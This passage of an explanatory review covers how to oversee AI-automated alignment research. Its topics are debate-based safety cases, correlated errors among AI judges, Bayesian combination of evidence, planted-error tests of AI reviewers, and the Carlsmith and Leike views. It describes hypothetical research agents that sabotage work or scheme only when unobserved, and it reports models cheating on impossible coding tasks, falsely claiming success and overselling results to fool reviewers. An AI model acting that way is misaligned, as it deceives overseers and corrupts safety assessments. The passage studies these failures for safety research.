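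Many novel claims have no passage that debaters can quote, and making debaters more persuasive won't supply an answer they don't know. For example, two debaters who knew all the medical literature of 1986 could not have settled whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's syndrome, because that took a trial with patients.

The hidden-text results should carry over better to claims whose evidence exists but is too large for the judge to read. An AAR may leave behind millions of lines of code and logs. A critic that finds the line where the control run stopped early does much the same job as a debater quoting a story. The programming tests are a good guide to other claims, where a critic can produce a counterexample that the judge can run.

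All the experiments above used questions whose answers someone already knew. A fairer test of debate on open questions would use research completed after the models' training data ends. The debaters would argue about what an experiment would show, and researchers would compare the judge's verdict with the actual result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using such projects to test oversight methods in general.

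### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

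The agent works in an isolated data centre, typically for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Its developers have trained it through debate and keep doing so while it is in use. The argument needs four claims, each with a gap to fill:

| Claim | What developers would still need |
|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game almost as well as possible | Evidence that it didn't avoid winning strategies on purpose, so that training would not reinforce them |
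| An agent that plays this well is rarely wrong | Protection against obfuscated arguments, and judges without systematic errors |
| Its error rate stays low in use | Retraining that keeps up with new tasks |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | A setting where serious harm takes many bad actions |

To see why the last claim matters, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between rounds of retraining and 0.1% of them are bad. Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile agent would choose those ten actions to do as much damage as possible. The company is safe if serious sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, but not if one false sentence in the final paper is enough. Under the sketch, a paper is therefore accepted only if it wins every one of several debates. This helps much less if the judges make the same mistake each time.

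Buhl and colleagues thought in 2025 that no one could yet make a strong argument of this kind. Since then, the maths experiment has shown that debate training can work with a weaker judge, but that critics learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critics. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in other industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

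### Judgements that experts dispute

Debate works best when a conclusion follows from steps that a person can check one by one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that judgements about safety do not follow from such steps. One example is judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. The answer is a probability, experts disagree about it, and it may be correlated with the answers to other questions.

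Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own proposal. Researchers may know from long experience that a plan won't work but may be unable to prove it step by step, so a debate could reject sound judgements. It could also accept false ones if a debater changes a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next. Questioning saved copies of the debaters would help here, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include that.

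Debate can handle probabilities if the judge scores them suitably. Barnes and Christiano consider a statement that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 relative to the honest one when the statement is true but loses 5.3 when it is false, so it does worse on average. Prover–estimator debate also scores probabilities, including those for combinations of subclaims.

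But a probability has to be scored against an answer, and at the end of a debate that answer comes from the judge. The judge can check a log if the last question is how long a control run lasted, but can only give an opinion if it is how much the experiment matters. The safety researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed about which proposal was better, and the theorems' guarantees don't hold if the final judgements are that unreliable.

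Breaking a disputed question into parts can still help if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Nobody has measured whether this is true for alignment research.

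## Combining checked results into a judgement that an AI system is safe

Developers who hand alignment research to AI systems eventually have to decide whether the next system is safe enough to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "overall safety assessment" for the estimate behind that decision. It is the probability, given all the evidence, that the next system is not scheming. The developers need this estimate to be well calibrated and to show a low risk.

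Checking individual claims cannot by itself establish the probability that an AI system is safe. A rerun can confirm that a model lied in 12% of its test answers, and a new benchmark can show that the result was not a quirk of the old one. Someone still has to judge what those results imply about a more capable system working unsupervised, and then combine many such judgements into one probability.

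### Why nobody can test the answer directly

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to automate alignment research in stages. People first confirm that today's AI agents are not scheming. Those agents and human researchers then work out how to align the next generation and assess the result. If the assessment is good enough, the new agents start work and help assess the generation after them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could lead people to release a dangerous system even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

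Wrongly clearing a scheming agent would also affect later generations, because that agent would then help assess its successors. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of making this mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 18%.

The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has a clear criterion for success, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such criterion, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can almost always recognise a bus in a photograph, even though few could write down rules for doing so. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically flawed, because asking more people doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

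Alignment research contains many of these tasks because researchers can't measure what they care about. They can't give a possibly dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they measure proxies, such as honesty benchmarks, signals inside the network, or the behaviour of weaker models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the real system.

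Research on making AI more capable gets better feedback than alignment research. Charlie Griffin, also at the AI Security Institute, gives an example in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). A developer who wants a profitable AI system could train it to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback, and the financial and legal risks grow gradually. In alignment research, the equivalent of the final step would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe what it does.

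Human judgement has often been wrong in science too. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them, but the first evidence that a safety assessment was overconfident may be a catastrophe.

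### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect worse from AI systems. One is optimisation pressure. Training an AI system on people's approval leaves in place the mistakes they miss, as in the earlier example of training against reviewers. AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were looking for.

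The amount of research is another problem. Reviewers who face thousands of papers will hurry, and the papers can depend on each other in more ways than anyone can trace. Some AI-generated solutions may also rely on concepts people don't understand, in which case they couldn't find the errors however long they spent.

AI systems share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The human figure comes from separate research and the models are old, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

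Current errors are often easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to company reports that Bowkis and colleagues cite. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would not have that kind of knowledge about an open research question.

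### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI assistants come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may be invalid.

Suppose ten studies each have a 90% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is not, and all ten come out favourable. If the studies are independent, each result multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

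Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case every study would come out favourable whether or not the system is safe. The ratio becomes

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 0.479 / 0.200 ≈ 2.4.

For someone who started with even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is now 29%. If the studies were independent, it would be about 0.002%. More accurate studies of the same kind would help only a little, because a flawed assumption gives an unsafe system a 20% chance of passing all of them. Even if a safe system always passed, ten favourable results would be only five times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, which leaves a 17% risk.

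| Studies, all favourable | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with a 20% chance of a shared flaw | Chance the system is unsafe, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |

After the first few studies, each further favourable result weakens the evidence of safety. Sound studies of a safe system should give an unfavourable result one time in ten, so a long run without one suggests that the studies can't produce one. After ten favourable results, the chance that the studies' shared assumption is wrong rises from 20% to 59%. If one of the ten were unfavourable, the odds of safety would be about 2,800 to 1, because in this example a flawed study never gives an unfavourable result, so a single one rules out the flaw. A real flaw would not prevent unfavourable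 results so completely, but researchers can apply the same idea by running their tests on a model that they know is unsafe. If that model also passes, passing the tests is not evidence of safety.

A company might respond by giving AI-generated research less weight. This would probably make it more cautious, and it would then need far more research to reach any conclusion. But discounting each study separately doesn't solve the problem. Counting every study at half strength (as the square root of 3) still gives odds of 243 to 1, about a hundred times too high.

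Testing the assumption itself is much more effective. If further work cut the chance of a flaw from 20% to 1%, the same ten results would favour safety by about 35 to 1, leaving a 2.7% risk. One more favourable study that didn't rely on the assumption would also help, tripling the odds to about 7 to 1.

### Drawing a map of the evidence

A Bayesian network can do this calculation for a large body of research. It is a diagram in which boxes represent uncertain things and arrows show which ones directly affect others. In the example, one box represents whether the system is safe, another represents whether the shared assumption is wrong, and arrows run from both to each of the ten studies. Researchers give each box a table of probabilities, and a program calculates what the results imply. Engineers have proposed such networks for safety cases, and Bowkis and colleagues mention them as a technique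 that might help.

The main weakness is that people have to supply the probabilities. If the analyst in the example had put the chance of a shared flaw at 0.1% instead of 20%, the final risk would have been 0.3% instead of 29%. The ten studies are the same in both cases, so the result depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has measured.

People also have to draw the network's arrows, and checking pairs of studies for a connection isn't enough. Suppose each of three studies has an even chance of being flawed, and the number of flawed studies is always odd. Any two look independent, but all three are flawed a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new AI system learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. A network leaves out any connection its builders haven't thought of, and its precise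 output may make the assessment look more reliable than it is.

### Reviewers from different companies

Another remedy is to have models from several developers check the same work. This helps less than the number of models suggests. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, then in statistical terms they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

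independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. However many similar judges someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

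Unanimous agreement among AI judges can be misleading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test used older models and included many examples on which people disagree. Newer models may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

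Choosing models from different families may also do little to stop false claims. If two reviewers have false pass rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two reviewers each pass 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will pass 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each reviewer's false pass rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 open models. The study used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted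 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Varied reviewers are more useful for finding errors than for voting on whether a paper is sound. One reviewer can find an error that all the others missed, and a person can then confirm it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found that the best of 11 AI reviewers caught 71 of 100 known errors, while all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. But a larger group also raises more false alarms.

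Using different methods can also help, because they fail for different reasons. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the papers a manuscript cites. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system in the comparison caught more than 26.7%. It had no such lead on machine learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already learned that literature in training.

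### A few decisive results

An assessment could rely on a small number of results, because shared assumptions are easier to trace among five results than among five thousand. An AI agent could select the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent regularly produce a few new pieces of research that capture the lessons of the whole collection. A second agent would read only those pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the new pieces would score, and developers could train agents to raise that score. People could then examine the new pieces thoroughly.

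No experiment has yet shown that this works, and the scoring method can reward false assumptions. If all the original papers share one, a summary that repeats it will predict their conclusions very well. The method can make such an assumption easier for people to notice, but the score gives the agent no reason to question it. Ideally, the new research would include an experiment whose result depends on whether the assumption is true.

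### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The earlier test with planted errors can also show which kinds of error reviewers miss. Litvak put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers. Some were false statements, and others were deletions of important information. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. None of the AI reviewers asked about either.

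This result is worrying for safety research, where the most important problem may be a test that nobody ran. But Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring, and did not measure false alarms.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. They also gave the reviewers unaltered copies to measure false positives. Skepthical found the most errors in astrophysics (70.6%), and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most in machine learning (81.1%). Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

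A catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 71% of the planted errors and also find 142 real ones, there were probably about 200 real errors, of which about 58 remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because authors have usually removed the obvious mistakes before review. Even reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors of some type could still be missing almost 10% of such errors.

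Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors throughout a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The hidden errors could include a faulty dataset that ten studies use, which could test how well people handle flaws that several studies share. But somebody has to think of an error before planting it, so if every researcher holds the same false belief about what makes a model safe, nobody will plant that error and the measured catch rate won't reflect it.

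### Judging the researcher as well as the research

All these remedies examine the research itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. For example, a reader can judge a physics textbook by following its arguments, or by looking into its authors' reputations and the review it went through.

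People usually judge a claim by both its content and its source. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because an ordinary person could hardly invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would not be evidence of innocence. Similarly, a code review that catches honest mistakes may be good enough for a trustworthy programmer but not for one who is hiding bugs.

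Carlsmith also sorts research by how well people can evaluate the output.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score has improved | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on tests |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
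| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Judging a safety plan for a system that nobody has built |

People have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research and more worried about conceptual research. For conceptual research, developers would have to rely more on evidence about the AI system that did the work.

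### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

The hope is that an AI system which does honest, careful work on tasks people can check will do the same on tasks they can't. Nobody can test this directly, since a direct test would require someone to grade the uncheckable work. But several kinds of experiment could provide indirect evidence:

- **Harder problems.** Researchers train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems slightly beyond their reach.
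- **Hidden results.** Physicists who don't know string theory use an AI system to try to reach a recent result that neither they nor the system has seen, much like the test of debate on new research suggested earlier.
- **Expert graders.** Non-experts supervise a system's training on tasks that only experts can judge properly. If its scores from the non-experts rise but its scores from the experts don't, it has learned to impress instead of doing better work.
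- **Flawed arguments.** Researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them unaided, and see whether AI help makes a difference.

The evidence would be strongest if researchers predicted the results in advance and the predictions held in many fields, including some that resemble conceptual alignment research. A single success on slightly harder maths problems would be little evidence about judging a safety plan. The system must also not be scheming, because a scheming system could do honest work whenever it expected people to check.

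Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI systems' success so far supports this hope. For example, AI systems write well even though writing has no exact criterion for success, but developers could train them on human feedback because people can easily tell good writing from bad. Training a system to predict the results of honesty tests might likewise teach it only about those tests, and what it learns will be a poor guide to honesty if the tests measure honesty poorly.

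There is also some evidence of poor carry-over. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems often oversold their work, left out problems and stopped early, mostly on large tasks or those that a program couldn't easily check. Separate AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them, even when he told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. These are one researcher's observations, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually hard work. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, but he expected it to last much longer on tasks where even experts often disagree.

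### The case for handing over more of the work

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people only have to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People could still understand its work, because alignment research is their own field. If they could eventually have solved the problem, the AI system could too, and much faster.

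Leike also points out that researchers can measure progress in much of the field. They can score training methods by the performance gap recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, and they can score models with automated audits. Anthropic's models improved markedly in those audits between May and November 2025. Leike describes the audits as very imperfect, but the best measure available.

Wen and colleagues, including Leike, conclude from the weak-to-strong experiments that automating research is already practical when a score can measure success. This would free people to work on vaguer problems that need human judgement. It would also make the choice of score more important, and the team expects designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck. Their conclusion doesn't establish that automation is safe, since the agents in those experiments sometimes cheated. Testing a system's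 method on new data can show that it exploited a score, but a poor judgement about what a result means is harder to catch. The team also expects that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify, and suggests training the agents to be understandable.

Carlsmith adds that automated experiments can improve evaluation methods. Thousands of AI researchers could test different forms of debate on questions with known answers, study how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and develop better tools for reading what happens inside a network. Developers could then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research. The early work would consist of experiments that people can already evaluate, so this approach isn't circular.

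### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that the hardest fuzzy tasks remain unsolved. Leike writes that his team worked on them for much of 2025 but made little progress. Carlsmith acknowledges that assembling a safety case is partly conceptual research and that automation could fail in many ways.

Researchers differ on how much difficult judgement remains once AI systems have done the measurable work. Leike says that decisions based on research taste take up very little of his team's time, and that AI systems without taste can try many ideas, keep the most promising and replicate those several times. Carlsmith thinks people can probably build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing much more of the experimental work they already do.

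Bowkis and colleagues expect difficult judgements throughout the work, even in tasks that look clear-cut. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the scenarios and how to interpret unclear results. People can't double-check every choice, and similar agents that replicate the work may repeat the same mistake. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since a wrong decision made in an hour about whether an experiment is relevant could invalidate a whole assessment.

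Griffin identifies another disagreement, about how much we can learn from experiments on today's models about systems far more capable than people. Leike expects the change from one to the other to be gradual enough for developers to adapt their safeguards with each new model. Gradual change would make surprises less likely, but it wouldn't remove a false assumption shared by every generation's assessment.

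Experiments could narrow the disagreement over combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on sets of related events whose outcomes researchers already know. An agent that treated related events as independent would be overconfident, and researchers could see this in its scores. People could take the same test, since their ability to combine evidence about AI safety is just as uncertain.
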